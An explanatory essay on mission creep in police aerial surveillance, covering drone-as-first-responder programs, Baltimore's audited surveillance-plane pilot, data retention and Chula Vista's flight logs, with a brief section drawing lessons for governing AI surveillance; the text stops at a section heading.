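# Mission Creep in Police Aerial Surveillance and Its Lessons for Governing AI Surveillance

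## Police aerial surveillance and the meaning of mission creep

Police aerial surveillance is the use of aircraft by police to watch, photograph or record people and places on the ground. Police have used helicopters and small planes for this for decades, and since the mid-2000s American police have increasingly used drones. Programs are usually approved first for stated purposes, such as finding missing people or getting a camera to a shooting before officers arrive. When police later use the aircraft for something else, critics call it mission creep. People use that phrase for quite different things, so its meanings need to be separated before anyone can ask how often it happens.

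### Four ways to watch from the air

Helicopters and crewed planes are the oldest method. Officers fly over a property or follow a suspect, using a camera or just binoculars. In an Alaska case that reached the state's supreme court in 2024, officers flew over a man's remote, wooded land, used a telephoto lens to look for drug cultivation, and then got a search warrant based on what they saw. The case appears in Life Safety Alliance's *A Response to the Concerns of Civil Liberties Groups* (2025), a defense of police drones written with a law enforcement training consortium and a policing center at Rutgers University.

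Wide-area imaging also uses a crewed plane, but the plane photographs much of a city continuously, so analysts can trace movements backward and forward in time. Baltimore's police hired a private company to do this.

Most police drones are much more limited. An officer takes one out of a patrol car, launches it at the scene and flies it by hand, typically to search for someone, to support a SWAT team or to photograph a crash. Because the pilot has to be at the scene, the drone is used only at events that officers were attending anyway.

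A drone as first responder (DFR) program drops that requirement. The drones wait at fixed sites, often on the roofs of police or fire stations. Staff listen to incoming emergency calls, and if they judge that a camera would help, a remote pilot sends a drone, often before any officer arrives. Staff stream the video to officers and log the flight afterward. Chula Vista, California, started the first such program in 2018. *Drone as First Responder*, a January 2026 brief from the Criminal Justice Technology Testing and Evaluation Center (CJTTEC), describes the program in Brookhaven, Georgia, a city of about 60,000. Brookhaven's drones were first on the scene for 72% of more than 1,700 calls in 2024, and took 70 seconds on average to arrive. Some departments are now automating the launch as well. Miami Beach is trying a feature that lets a drone take off by itself and fly to an officer's body-worn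 camera.

The cost of an additional flight varies widely among these methods. Brookhaven's police say that traditional air support takes significant money, coordination and lead time, and that a drone response costs around 10% as much as sending an officer and a car. Once a charged drone is on a roof, sending it to a noise complaint costs about as much as sending it to a robbery, which is probably why so much of the argument about mission creep concerns DFR.

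### Who approves a program, and what they approve

Under the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) ordinary rules, a certified pilot must keep the drone in sight, so a DFR program normally needs a beyond-line-of-sight waiver. More than 1,000 public safety agencies had one by February 2026. According to the FAA's *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization* (2025), a waiver lasts 48 months, and most applicants choose the version that keeps the drone low or close to buildings and trees. The conditions are about collisions, and the drone needs anti-collision lights. The reason for a flight matters mainly when the drone passes over people, because it must have a parachute or meet another safety standard unless there is a life-safety emergency. Agencies report accidents but not routine flights. The FAA's staff describe DFR as "a concept, not a special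 set of flight regulations", and none of the conditions they list would stop a department from sending its drone to a loud party.

States and cities decide what police may use drones for. At least 18 states require police to get a warrant before using a drone for surveillance or to gather evidence, with exceptions for emergencies, consent and some other cases, such as search and rescue. Minnesota's legislature has gone further and listed the permitted uses. A California law, AB 481, requires local elected officials to approve both the purchase of drones and the policy for their use, after public comment. Elsewhere the police department may write its own policy, sometimes after asking for advice. Brookhaven's police, for example, showed their draft to the district attorney and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU).

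Anyone looking for mission creep would have to compare a department's drone use with that policy. A typical policy covers who may authorize a flight, who may fly, what pilots must not record, how long the department keeps video, and how it documents missions. Life Safety Alliance publishes a sample adapted from Chula Vista's. The sample bans random surveillance, harassment and personal errands, but it describes the drones' purpose only as the department's mission of protecting lives and property when other means are unavailable or less effective. It doesn't list the types of calls that qualify. A police lawyer could fit nearly any use under that wording, so a department with such a policy will hardly ever exceed it.

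### What counts as creep

Scholars of technology usually call the general phenomenon function creep. Prins (2011), in *Function creep*, described it as adding new functions to systems meant for other purposes, or linking data collected for one function to systems that serve another. Koops (2021) gives the fullest analysis in *The concept of function creep*. He observed that hundreds of publications a year used the term, but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. He defines function creep as a change in the "proper activity" of a data-processing system that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable".

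The "proper activity" is roughly what the system is supposed to be doing. The change has to be transformative, meaning a change in kind and not just more of the same. It also has to be imperceptible, in that each step looks like a small continuation of the last one. This makes the change contestable, because people missed a debate they should have had. Koops also uses this to distinguish function creep from innovation. Both add functions, but in function creep too few people acknowledge that the change is big enough to need discussing.

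This is a good account of why people object, but it is hard to apply to a flight log because reasonable people can disagree about whether a change was transformative or imperceptible. For police aircraft, a simpler definition of mission creep is the use of a surveillance system beyond its approved purposes. Applying this definition requires only the approval and a record of what the police did.

More flying is not enough to meet this test. Three things can happen to a program, and people on both sides tend to run them together:

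- **Volume growth** is more flights for the same authorized purposes. A department that sends drones to 3,000 reports of armed people instead of 300 is watching far more of the city and still doing what it said it would.
- **Approved expansion** is a new use that the body entitled to decide has openly adopted. Illinois legislators did this in 2023 when they let police watch public events with drones.
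- **Unapproved expansion** is a new use that begins without any decision by that body. This is mission creep in the strict sense.

Whether an expansion counts as approved then depends largely on which body decides. If a city council approved the policy, a chief who adds a new use by memo has made an unapproved expansion. The same memo would be an approved expansion if the chief had written the policy, though residents under the drone would notice no difference.

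The policy also permits more than police promise. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, warned in 2024 that a tool police promote for violent crime can quickly be used to police homelessness or minor infractions. The ACLU has pointed to Chula Vista flights for loud music and a water leak. These are fair complaints about how police promote the tool, but whether such uses are mission creep depends on whether the approval included the limits police promised.

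### Five dimensions of expansion

A surveillance program can grow even if its purpose stays the same. Markus Naarttijärvi, who has traced Swedish surveillance law from 1945 onward, made this point in *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (2022), an essay for the site Verfassungsblog. He distinguishes between how detailed a picture surveillance gives of a person, how many people and subjects it can reach, and what safeguards surround it. For aircraft, a slightly finer division into five dimensions is useful.

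**Purposes** are the kinds of event for which police may fly.

**People tracked** are those the aircraft may follow or record. This group can grow, as it did under surveillance law in Sweden. A 1973 terrorism law allowed preventive wiretaps only on suspected members of terrorist organizations whom the state wanted to deport but could not, usually no more than three people a year. A 2007 law allowed preventive surveillance of anyone the security service had particular reason to expect would commit certain serious crimes.

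**Data kept** covers what police store and for how long. Police keep ordinary drone footage for 30 days in New York, 90 in Chula Vista and about 180 in Brookhaven. A department that extends retention from 30 days to 180 can look much further back without flying more.

**Agencies with access** are all the bodies that can see the material, and some may be private. In Asheville, North Carolina, businesses that host police drone docks on their roofs get access to aerial data in return.

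**Technical capability** is what the equipment can do. EFF reported in 2026 that the police supplier Flock Safety had turned its drones into flying license plate readers, a change that takes very little extra software. The plain test of mission creep works least well here, because the wording of an approval can stay the same while its practical meaning changes. Naarttijärvi found that Swedish legislators first judged phone metadata to be not very sensitive when it meant the numbers dialed from a landline, and kept repeating that judgment almost word for word even when metadata could show a mobile phone's location from minute to minute.

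None of the five covers loosening rules by changing who must sign off. In 2012, for example, Sweden let its law enforcement agencies authorize their own access to historical metadata without court approval.

To see how the dimensions work together, suppose a town council approves one drone for finding missing persons. A year later, the police are also sending it to noise complaints.

| Dimension | What the council approved | A year later | Form of expansion |
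|---|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Finding missing persons | Dispatchers also send the drone to noise complaints; nobody asks the council | Unapproved |
| People tracked | The missing person, plus passers-by on the route | Party hosts and guests, whom police identify from the video | Unapproved |
| Data kept | Police delete video after 30 days | Police delete it after 90 days, following a council vote | Approved |
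| Agencies with access | The police department | The housing office too, because a sergeant gave it a login | Unapproved |
| Technical capability | A daylight camera | The same camera | None |

Suppose that searches for missing persons also rose from 10 to 25 in the year. That is growth in volume, and nobody should count it against the police. The retention vote is harder to classify. The council approved the expansion, but if its members thought they were voting on footage of searches in the woods, they did not know that they were also tripling the time police keep footage of parties. Koops's word "imperceptibly" fits this case rather well, and the plain test does not detect it.

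### Can expansion be legitimate?

Using police aerial surveillance beyond its original purpose is often justified, because nobody drafting a policy can foresee every good use. Prins calls function creep an inherent feature of innovation. Life Safety Alliance argues that many of the uses the ACLU classes as mission creep are justified in the right circumstances. For example, police might receive a credible tip that someone plans to bomb a synagogue but be unable to reach the suspect quickly. It also quotes Matthew Silver, a lawyer, who recalls that drones spotted people carrying long guns at the 2017 "Unite the Right" rally in Charlottesville. In Asheville, drone docks that had served everyday police calls helped with search and rescue after Hurricane Helene.

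A drone can be useful even for a noise complaint, because it may show that the party has already ended and that no armed officer needs to knock on a door. Chula Vista's police say that drones have let them avoid sending a patrol unit to more than 4,000 calls, though EFF wants independent researchers to check that claim.

Even when a new use is good, the police department should not be the one to approve it. If noise complaints prove to be a sensible use of drones, the police can take their flight records to the council and ask for permission. Waiting does little harm, because noise complaints are rarely urgent. Emergencies need a faster route, such as a standing exception that requires a report afterward. Most states that require warrants for drones already make exceptions for emergencies. Prins, who accepts that functions will grow, wants governments to be open enough that citizens can check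 how officials weighed the interests.

Silver argues that "a tightly drafted policy will negate" concerns about mission creep. He may be right about a policy that lists purposes, but the sample policy at the back of the same report does not list them.

A more serious difficulty is that voting does not always stop the drift. In 1988 a Swedish parliamentary committee considered extending preventive surveillance beyond people awaiting deportation and called further exceptions "out of the question". Legislators approved every later step, and when the government extended the surveillance in 2007, it cited the old deportation rules as proof that the new ones were not unprecedented. Expiry dates are one remedy, because they force somebody to defend the whole program again, not just the latest addition. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on a Chinese scheme for identifying AI agents,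 proposes sunset clauses and periodic review against the same kind of drift, along with an independent overseer with enforcement power. EFF likewise asks cities to re-evaluate drone programs regularly and keep open the option of ending them.

### Why the record matters for AI

People worry about the same drift in AI systems. An essay for the AI Now Institute gives the example of a system that controls workers' access to a site and that an employer then repurposes to track attendance or check for face masks. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a paper on drone swarms in disaster response, warns that a system built for flood mapping may later support border surveillance. Much of this concerns what could happen. Police aerial surveillance has a longer history, with dated approvals and flight logs, so one can sometimes compare what officials authorized with what the police did. The comparison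 with AI is imperfect because a new use of a drone generally takes a new flight, whereas software can be used to analyze video the police already hold for a new purpose.

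## An independent audit of Baltimore's surveillance planes

Baltimore is probably the best-documented case of mission creep in police aviation, because its police department let outside lawyers examine a surveillance program while it was running. The lawyers were from the Policing Project, a center at New York University School of Law that works with police and communities on rules for policing. They published their audit in November 2020, attached to a court filing, Friedman, Heydari and Isaacs's *Brief of the Policing Project as Amicus Curiae* (2020). They found that the police had followed most of their rules, but had started tracking people in a way that nobody outside the department had approved and had kept most of their footage after promising to delete it.

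### The 2016 flights

The planes first flew in January 2016, without the public's knowledge. The police had hired Persistent Surveillance Systems (PSS), an Ohio company, to take wide-area images of the city. PSS worked under a friendlier name, the Baltimore Community Support Program, whose flight log (2016) lists about a hundred imaging sessions, all but six of them over west Baltimore. The sessions produced 314 hours of imagery, or 1.13 million images.

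PSS's analysts wrote more than 90 briefings for detectives. Many were about murders, shootings and rapes, but some were about hit-and-runs, illegal dumping and illegal dirt bike riding. The analysts sometimes followed people almost in real time.

Bloomberg revealed the flights on August 23, 2016. Mayor Stephanie Rawlings-Blake supported them but said she had only recently learned of them. After a public outcry the police ended the program, although the log shows one more flight, of nearly four hours, on September 7.

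The police had told the public that PSS kept images for 45 days unless a case needed them. But Jay Stanley of the ACLU reported in *Baltimore Aerial Surveillance Program Retained Data Despite 45-Day Privacy Policy Limit* (2016) that the police commissioner told the city's public defenders in September 2016 that PSS had saved every image since the first flight. The defenders had asked the police on August 26 to preserve footage that might clear their clients. That was a good reason to keep images from then on, but under a 45-day rule, PSS should already have deleted everything from before July 12. PSS still had all of it in November 2020, because the police had told it to keep everything and never withdrew the instruction.

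Stanley also recalls that Ross McNutt, the president of PSS, assured him that the company would use the system only for "major crimes", a category that does not easily include illegal dumping.

Baltimore Fishbowl's *BPD's Aerial Surveillance Program Holds Potential, Needs Study* describes a review by the Police Foundation, a policing research group, which concluded that the flights weren't secret and merely extended tools the police already used. The claim about existing tools is arguable, since Baltimore already had hundreds of street cameras watching public places. But it is hard to accept that the flights weren't secret when the mayor had only just found out about them.

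Strictly speaking, the dirt-bike work was not mission creep, because there was no approved purpose for it to exceed. The problem in 2016 was that nobody outside the police had approved the surveillance for any purpose, and McNutt's assurance was only a promise made in a meeting.

### The public pilot

In December 2019 a new commissioner, Michael Harrison, announced that he wanted to bring the planes back for six months, though two months earlier he had called himself "skeptical" of the idea. This time the police planned three public meetings. They held one on March 11, 2020, then canceled the other two because of the pandemic and streamed their presentation on Facebook instead. On April 1 the city's Board of Estimates approved a contract with PSS. The planes flew from May 1 to October 31.

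Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, agreed to pay about $3.7 million. Because the money went straight to PSS, the City Council never voted. The council would have had to pass an ordinance if the police had received the money and then paid PSS.

Arnold Ventures and the police also required outside evaluations, which is unusual and to their credit. RAND studied whether the planes helped solve crimes, and its preliminary report of January 2021 linked them to a slightly higher rate of solving serious crimes. Two local universities collected residents' views, one through a survey reported in *Baltimore Aerial Investigation Research Project* (Cotten, Wasileski and colleagues, 2020). The Policing Project examined civil rights and civil liberties.

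### From a dot to a name

The system needed the planes, the city's cameras on the ground and people to connect the two. PSS employed 25 to 30 trackers and analysts in Baltimore, most of them hired locally. An ordinary investigation went like this:

1. A plane circled the city and took one picture a second with an array of 12 cameras. A computer on board stitched the 12 pictures together, corrected the distortion and laid the result over a street map. Each finished image covered about 32 square miles and reached PSS's office in three to five seconds.
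2. A detective asked for help with a particular crime. An analyst opened the images for that time and place and looked for movement. A person was one to a few pixels and a car 15 to 20, so the analyst could not see a face, a skin color or a license plate.
3. The analyst clicked on a dot, moved one second forward or backward, and clicked again. Repeating this produced a "track" of where the person or car had gone. An hour of imagery took at least two hours of work. The analyst then labeled each track as a likely suspect, an associate, a witness, someone not involved, or undetermined.
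4. PSS's software showed the exact moment at which the dot passed a camera on the ground. Analysts had direct access to CitiWatch, the city's network of street cameras, and could pull a still image showing a face, clothing or a plate. If the dot passed a license plate reader, the detective looked up the plate for that moment.
5. The detective turned the plate into a name using motor vehicle records, or showed the face to a witness, or ran it through facial recognition software.

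PSS had to give the police a first briefing within 18 hours and a full report within 72. If detectives already had a plate number, they could also look up when a license plate reader had last recorded it, and an analyst could then find the car in the aerial images and track it forward and backward in time.

The images were low resolution partly because the planes photographed so much ground at once and partly by choice. PSS capped the resolution in its software so that analysts could not identify anyone from the air, and the police often described the system as "one pixel per person". That description is about right but misleading about how well the system protected people, since identification happened on the ground. One person whom analysts tracked passed more than 70 CitiWatch cameras. In another case, analysts followed a suspect past a private shop's camera, and detectives used the footage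 and facial recognition to find and arrest him.

Analysts recorded some fairly intimate details. In one report, they tracked a woman to a shopping mall, a food market and a gas station. In another, they noted that the resident of a house had driven to a university and that no classes were in session.

The tracking often failed too. Analysts lost people under clouds and in traffic. They lost everyone at nightfall and had to find them again the next day, which was easy if a car had stayed parked outside a house overnight but might be impossible otherwise. But PSS had enough trackers, who earned $12 to $17 an hour, to meet every request the police made.

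### The rules and who checked them

On its web page about the *Civil Rights & Civil Liberties Audit of Baltimore's Aerial Investigation Research (AIR)*, the Policing Project says that the program "largely adhered" to its rules, with some significant deviations. Seven rules from the contract and the police's public statements matter here.

| Rule for 2020 | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Investigate only homicides and attempted murders, shootings with injuries, armed robberies and carjackings, unless the commissioner approves others in writing | Police kept to the list, and the commissioner approved nothing else |
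| Track people and vehicles to and from crime scenes | Police also made requests that did not start from a crime scene |
| Delete images after 45 days unless an investigation needs them | PSS kept a substantial majority indefinitely |
| Do not fly at night | PSS flew only in daylight |
| Give no real-time help except in an emergency, at the commissioner's written request | The shortest delay was a few hours |
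| Let only the police start an investigation | PSS complied, although it wanted to start work as soon as a call reached dispatch |
| Have an outside firm check compliance | The firm started in July and had not finished by late November |

These findings are based on documents, interviews with police and PSS staff, and calls with both every two weeks. The auditors never saw the operation in person because their university restricted travel in mid-March 2020, so they held video conferences instead. Before publishing, they sent a draft to the police and PSS and asked for corrections, and both helped. The police therefore had a chance to dispute the audit's descriptions of particular tracking requests.

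The auditors often qualify their findings as true to the best of their knowledge. They could not tell how well PSS's data security worked in practice, and they had no data on the race of the people whom analysts tracked. Arnold Ventures, which paid for the flights, also paid for the audit and had previously funded the Policing Project, but there is no obvious sign that this made the auditors lenient.

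The compliance firm's late start left a bigger gap in oversight. Nobody had secured the money for the firm when the flights began, so for two months no outsider checked requests against the contract. PSS's own compliance officer checked who had opened which data, but not whether the contract allowed that kind of request. The audit therefore gives examples of the extra tracking but no count of it.

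### Supplemental requests

The rule about crime scenes made the planes useless for most crimes. According to the Baltimore Police Department's *Aerial Investigation Research (AIR) Pilot Program Mid Term Review* (2020), the city had 981 crimes of the listed types between May 1 and August 20. Only 215 happened while a plane was flying, and 117 of those were in the area it was photographing. For the other 88% of the 981 crimes, the images included no crime scene to start from.

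That is probably why the police began to make what they and PSS called supplemental requests, a term that does not appear in the contract. The department's lawyers approved the idea during the pilot. As far as the auditors could tell, each request still concerned a crime on the approved list, but the tracking could start from any place or vehicle that detectives thought useful.

Police sometimes asked analysts to watch a building. In one case they asked analysts to record any vehicles arriving at or leaving the home of a woman whose child was a person of interest in a shooting. Analysts watched the house over two days, tracked the people who came and went, and traced one vehicle backward in time past several cameras on the ground. In another case analysts watched a residence and followed three vehicles. The auditors also saw a request to watch a location to build a list of a person's "associates",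 but they did not see PSS deliver the list.

Other requests were to follow a vehicle. PSS traced one car on July 17, 18 and 22 and gave the police a list of 11 places where it had stopped, with the times. Two were gas stations. On the last day the analysts noted that a woman was driving, and they logged her three stops as well.

PSS limited such investigations to four days. It chose that limit in light of a Supreme Court decision that police need a warrant to obtain seven days of a person's cell phone location records. Detectives could ask for another four days, but the auditors saw no case in which they did.

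Figures in the police review imply that at least nine of the 107 cases started from something other than a visible crime scene. The review's count of cases "includes supplemental requests". By August 20 the program had worked on 22 homicides, although only 17 had happened in view of a plane, and on 27 shootings, although only 23 had. The number of cases that started elsewhere may have been higher than nine, because detectives did not ask for help with every crime the planes had photographed. For each homicide or shooting in view that they skipped, one more of the cases worked must have started elsewhere.

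The review also counts in the police's favor, because they published the phrase "supplemental requests" in September 2020. But they did not explain the phrase, and a resident who read the table could not have guessed its meaning.

The police had an argument that the contract allowed all this. It did not prohibit other kinds of tracking, and it let analysts report on "people and vehicles that met with people who were tracked from the crime scene", so it clearly allowed tracking some people who had never been at a scene. The auditors concede some ambiguity, but they point out that even this clause begins with somebody at the scene, and that the many references to crime scenes would have no effect if tracking could start anywhere. I think most readers of the contract would agree with them. McNutt had also told a federal court, in a sworn declaration, that analysts would track people to and from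 crime scenes, and PSS had said the same at community meetings.

If that reading is right, supplemental requests are mission creep in the strict sense. The Board of Estimates approved one kind of tracking, and the police added another without a vote or an announcement. The purpose was still to solve murders and robberies, but the police could now track more people, including anyone visiting a suspect's mother.

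### Why the crime scene mattered

The auditors call tracking from a crime scene "self-auditing". Police record the time and place of a crime, so anyone checking a request later can look up whether, for example, a shooting happened at the stated place and time and whether the track starts there. Starting from a crime scene also left detectives little choice about whom to track, because analysts followed the people who were there. Detectives were not supposed to choose their cases either, since the police required them to request aerial help for every listed crime.

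None of this works for a request to watch a house. Somebody has to decide which house to watch, for how long, and which visitors to follow, and the reason is recorded in an email at best. An inspector could confirm that a shooting had happened and still not know whether watching the mother's home was reasonable. In a city whose police were under a federal court order because of racially discriminatory enforcement, that discretion is a real drawback even if nobody misused it, and the auditors found no evidence either way.

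Self-auditing shows that a track began in the right place, but it does little to protect a passer-by whom analysts follow home before deciding that he wasn't involved. It also becomes a weaker check as analysts move from the person at the scene to someone he met, and then to where that person came from.

### The limits that held

The police kept to the list of crimes throughout the pilot. The commissioner could have added to it by signing a letter, but he didn't. Somebody asked during the pilot whether PSS could look for people with open arrest warrants for the listed crimes, such as murder. After some internal debate, the police decided that the contract did not allow it.

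Oddly, the police turned down a use backed by a murder warrant, for which a judge had already found probable cause against a named person, yet accepted one in which analysts followed whoever visited a relative's house. These decisions suggest that the police were trying to follow the contract, at least as their lawyers read it, and were reading it clause by clause. They also show that a written limit can stop a use that most people would find sympathetic.

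The 2020 rules were narrower than what the police had done in 2016. They dropped hit-and-runs, dumping and dirt bikes, along with routine help in near real time. A comparison with 2016 alone would therefore suggest that the mission had shrunk.

The program also shrank in a way the police had not advertised. PSS had described three uses for the planes: solving crimes, helping defense lawyers, and checking officers' accounts in cases of alleged misconduct. During the pilot, PSS did only the first. It contacted public defenders and bar groups, but no defense lawyer asked for images from the 2020 flights, and the auditors saw no misconduct case that used them.

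Coverage also differed from the plan. PSS was to fly three planes on four routes that together covered the locations of 92% of the previous year's murders. For most of the pilot it had one or two working planes, and in the first five months 99% of flights were on the east and west routes, which center on mostly Black neighborhoods. It flew the northern route, over some of the city's wealthiest areas, only twice. PSS later widened the area covered by each plane from 32 to 45 square miles and said that this removed any racial disparity. The auditors were not convinced, because the wider area took in more Black neighborhoods as well as more white ones. The people under surveillance were a different group from the one on the map the city had approved, though this is not mission creep.

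### What happened to the 45 days

The police told a federal court that PSS would delete the "vast majority" of its images after 45 days. But PSS deleted nothing for the first three months. On July 20 the police ordered it to suspend deletion so that detectives who had not yet learned to use the program could catch up on old cases. They lifted the order at the end of August.

Regular deletion then began, but it removed much less than the rule implied. Whenever the police asked about a crime and PSS had relevant images, PSS kept that entire day's images, for the whole area under the planes, indefinitely. The police could then use them in any other case. The auditors say PSS did this because its software could not reliably save only part of an image, and because it preferred to keep the full day in case a prosecutor or defense lawyer needed it. That preference wasn't unreasonable, since Baltimore's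 public defenders had asked for exactly that in 2016.

A rough calculation shows how quickly such a rule fills the archive. The police said afterward that the program had aided about 200 cases, and the pilot lasted 184 days. Suppose that each case concerns one day, that every day is equally likely, and that cases are independent of each other. Then there are 200/184, or about 1.09, cases per day on average, and the chance that a given day has no case is e^(−1.09), or about 34%. The share of days that PSS would keep is therefore

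1 − e^(−200/184) ≈ 66%.

Even if PSS had to delete all imagery not needed for a case, about 122 of the 184 days would remain on its servers, which is consistent with the auditors' description of "a substantial majority".

The assumptions are crude. Cases that bunch together, for example on busy weekends, would lower the estimate. Supplemental requests raised it by extending cases to more than one day. If every case had concerned two days, PSS would have kept 89%. Bad weather also raises the estimate, because the cases fall on fewer flying days. With 150 flying days, the estimate is 74%.

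The number of cases matters most to how much footage is kept. With 20 cases instead of 200, PSS would have kept footage from only about 10% of days. A retention limit with this exception looks strict when officials approve it but gets looser as the police find the program more useful, even though its wording stays the same.

The police adopted a much tighter rule after the pilot. By then Baltimore had elected a mayor, Brandon Scott, who opposed the planes. The police kept sending PSS requests about old images until December 8, 2020, the day Scott took office, more than five weeks after the last flight. In January 2021 PSS deleted most of the archive. For each case it kept only the images from 15 minutes before the first point on a track to 15 minutes after the last, cropped to within a quarter of a mile of the track.

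According to the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Maryland, PSS kept 953,337 of 6,683,312 images, or 14.2% (*Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department*, 2021). That percentage overstates how much imagery remained, because the images were cropped. A circle with a quarter-mile radius covers about 0.2 square miles and a full image covers 32, so an image cropped around a short track keeps less than 1% of the original area. Images cropped around long tracks keep more.

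The police believed this was the minimum needed to support the prosecution and defense in the 200 cases. If so, the 66% was never necessary. The software problem also seems to have been fixable, since PSS was cropping images within two months of the audit.

The court says the police still held 6,683,312 images at the end of the pilot, but it also describes the 14.2% as a share of all the images the planes had captured. If the two totals are the same, the 45-day rule had led to almost no deletions.

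### What the courts heard

Baltimore activists sued in April 2020, before the planes took off, arguing that the program violated the Fourth Amendment. The city's lawyers told the Fourth Circuit that analysts tracked people to and from crime scenes, that a track could last at most twelve hours, and that PSS would delete images after 45 days unless they led to an arrest. They said police used the system to identify people, not to follow people they had already identified.

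The Policing Project knew by then that this was not how the program worked. About a week before the court heard arguments on September 10, it told the city's lawyers so, by phone and in writing. The lawyers filed a correction saying that analysts could also track people who had met someone from the crime scene, and gave the example of a getaway car parked a few blocks away. The correction did not mention supplemental requests or change the statement about 45 days.

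On November 5 a panel of judges ruled two to one for the city. The majority wrote that the police would not track anyone who was not at the scene of a violent crime, and it counted the 45-day limit among the program's important safeguards. Three weeks later the Policing Project filed its brief, with the audit attached, and asked the court to withdraw the decision because it rested on wrong facts. The Policing Project took no side on the constitutional question and wrote that the lawyers may have acted in good faith.

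The city denied misleading anyone. In their *Response in Opposition to the Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2020), Moore, Walden and colleagues argued that the appeal was about a decision made before the first flight, so only the facts before the judge at that time were relevant. The activists' lawyer had said much the same in court. The argument is reasonable, since appeals courts normally do not take new evidence, and it would explain why the city's lawyers left out what happened over the summer.

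They also disputed the facts, saying that the three-day trace amounted to about eight hours of tracking, with long gaps: just under two hours on the first day, a little over five on the second and one on the third. They called the disagreement a matter of "semantics" because by "tracking over several days" they had meant following somebody without interruption. They are right that PSS never did that, and could not have. But a judge who read that the police could not track a person over several days would hardly have expected a list of 11 stops between July 17 and July 22.

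They gave the same answer on retention, saying the dispute was over the meaning of "image". Each image covers 32 square miles, so keeping one that a case needs does mean keeping the whole area. But PSS took one image per second, and this does not explain why it kept all the others from the same day. Rachel Simmonsen, the lawyer who argued the appeal, stated under penalty of perjury that she had believed the retention claim to be consistent with the record and with "actual practice". I don't doubt that she believed it, but it was wrong, and the police department could have told her so, since it had itself suspended deletion in July.

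The response says nothing about supplemental requests, although they were the auditors' main finding.

The full court reheard the case and ruled against the program in June 2021. It said it did not rely on the audit, which was not part of the record, and it did not question the lawyers' candor. Still, without the audit the public would have had no account of how the police had used the planes, because the contract, the public meetings and two rounds of federal litigation had not produced one.

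### The 14 recommendations

The auditors took no position on whether a city should have such planes. They listed what any city that wants them should do:

1. Define the system's capabilities and its links to other systems at the start, and require notice and approval before expanding them.
2. Make the police publish a use policy before the first flight.
3. List the crimes that police may investigate with it.
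4. Justify, with evidence, where the planes fly.
5. Require a documented factual basis for each investigation, and in some cases a judge's approval.
6. Set rules for tracking victims, witnesses and associates.
7. Add protection for protests, places of worship and similar activities.
8. Set clear limits on how long data may be kept.
9. Set rules for data security and access.
10. Study the noise and reduce it.
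11. Give defense lawyers access to the images.
12. Report to the public regularly.
13. Audit strictly.
14. Specify consequences for breaking the rules.

The tenth may look out of place, but 43 of the 63 complaints that the police had received by September 2020 were about noise.

Baltimore's experience casts doubt on the third recommendation, a list of crimes, which the auditors present as the way to avoid mission creep. The city had such a list and the police obeyed it, but they still expanded the kind of tracking they did for those crimes. The fifth recommendation addresses this problem more directly by suggesting two levels of tracking. For tracking to and from a crime scene, a detective would swear that a listed crime had occurred, and analysts could cover the three hours before and after it. For anything broader, the police would need probable cause that a particular person or vehicle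 had committed the crime, perhaps with a court order, and could track only that person or vehicle.

Under that rule, the police might well have been able to follow the car with the 11 stops, if they had good evidence about it, but they could not have asked analysts to follow everyone who visited the mother's house. The proposal is therefore stricter than what the police did when they had discretion over whom to follow. It is more permissive in one respect, because it would have let them use the planes to find people with open murder warrants, which the 2020 contract had prevented.

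It needs the thirteenth and fourteenth recommendations to work. The Baltimore contract had rules but no penalties for breaking them, and the outside auditor arrived two months late and reported to the police.

The auditors would also have preferred that the City Council make the decision, rather than the Board of Estimates, because they saw the council as more representative and able to attach conditions. Although the council could refuse to fund a surveillance program, it could not write the rules for one. Maryland's legislature still controlled the city's police in 2020, as it had since 1860, and Baltimore's members made up about an eighth of the state senate. In 2019 the state's House of Delegates voted 137 to 0 to give the city control of its police department, but the bill died in the senate.

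## Flight logs, dispatch records and waiver counts

Baltimore's auditors could describe individual tracking requests because the police opened their files. Most drone programs have had no such audit, so outsiders rely on what the department publishes. Chula Vista, a city between San Diego and the Mexican border, publishes more than most. Since April 2021 its police have posted a map, a time and usually a reason for each drone flight, and reporters have used the log to look for mission creep. They found many gaps in the record but little that clearly broke the department's written policy, partly because the policy forbids little.

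### What Chula Vista's drones were for

According to the Chula Vista Police Department's web page *Drone Program*, the department set up a committee in December 2015 to study drones, consulted the public, and began flying drones for tactical work in 2017. The retired captain who designed the DFR program framed it as a response to a 2016 police shooting in nearby El Cajon. But the drone news site DroneXL (2024) reported that public records show the department had been exploring drones for nearly a year before the shooting.

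The DFR program began on October 22, 2018. Police launched drones from the roof of headquarters to 911 calls and other reports of emergencies, such as crimes in progress, fires, traffic accidents and dangerous people. The remote pilot, or teleoperator, hears the calls in real time through Live911 software. At first the drones flew no more than a mile. An FAA waiver extended that to three miles in May 2019, and by November 2021 the launch sites covered the whole city. The purposes stayed the same, but many more people now lived under the flight paths.

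It is unclear which uses are authorized, because officials have described them in at least three ways. The written policy bans general surveillance and general patrol but otherwise lets police fly to calls for service and emergencies and for criminal investigations. The City of Chula Vista's *Statement on the Matter of Arturo Castañares* (2025) is narrower, stating that drones fly "only in response to calls for police services". The narrowest description comes from a police spokesman, Manny Salazar, who said in 2026, "We only use them for high-priority calls," as quoted in UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*, a reprint of a San Diego Union-Tribune article.

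A noise complaint fits the policy and the city's statement but hardly fits Salazar's statement. Only the policy is binding, so sending a drone to a loud party would break a spokesman's promise but would not be mission creep in the strict sense.

### What a log records

A typical flight log entry lists the date, launch time, a short reason, an incident number and a rough location. For example, a drone launched at 3:50 p.m. on September 1, 2026 for "Vandalism" at the 700 block of Bay Boulevard, incident CVL087437. The police also write after-action reports with a little more detail. The California Court of Appeal's *Castañares v. Superior Court of San Diego County* (2023) quotes one about a "person down" call. The teleoperator had heard on Live911 that an elderly man had fallen, and the fire department was already helping him when the drone arrived.

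Dispatch records list calls for service, whether or not a drone responded. An investigator can match each flight in the logs to a call by its incident number or, if it has none, by looking for a call close in time and near the flight's path. Flights that still have no matching call are worth investigating further.

Staff enter some of this data by hand. The Chula Vista police warn that their flight database and activity dashboard are separate, that both rely on data entry, and that the figures may differ from actual flights. Some newer programs link their systems automatically, but this improves only the records made afterward. The statistics on the *San Rafael PD Flight Dashboard* in California start on February 20, 2026, when the department finished connecting its drones to its dispatch system.

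### WIRED's analysis and the police reply

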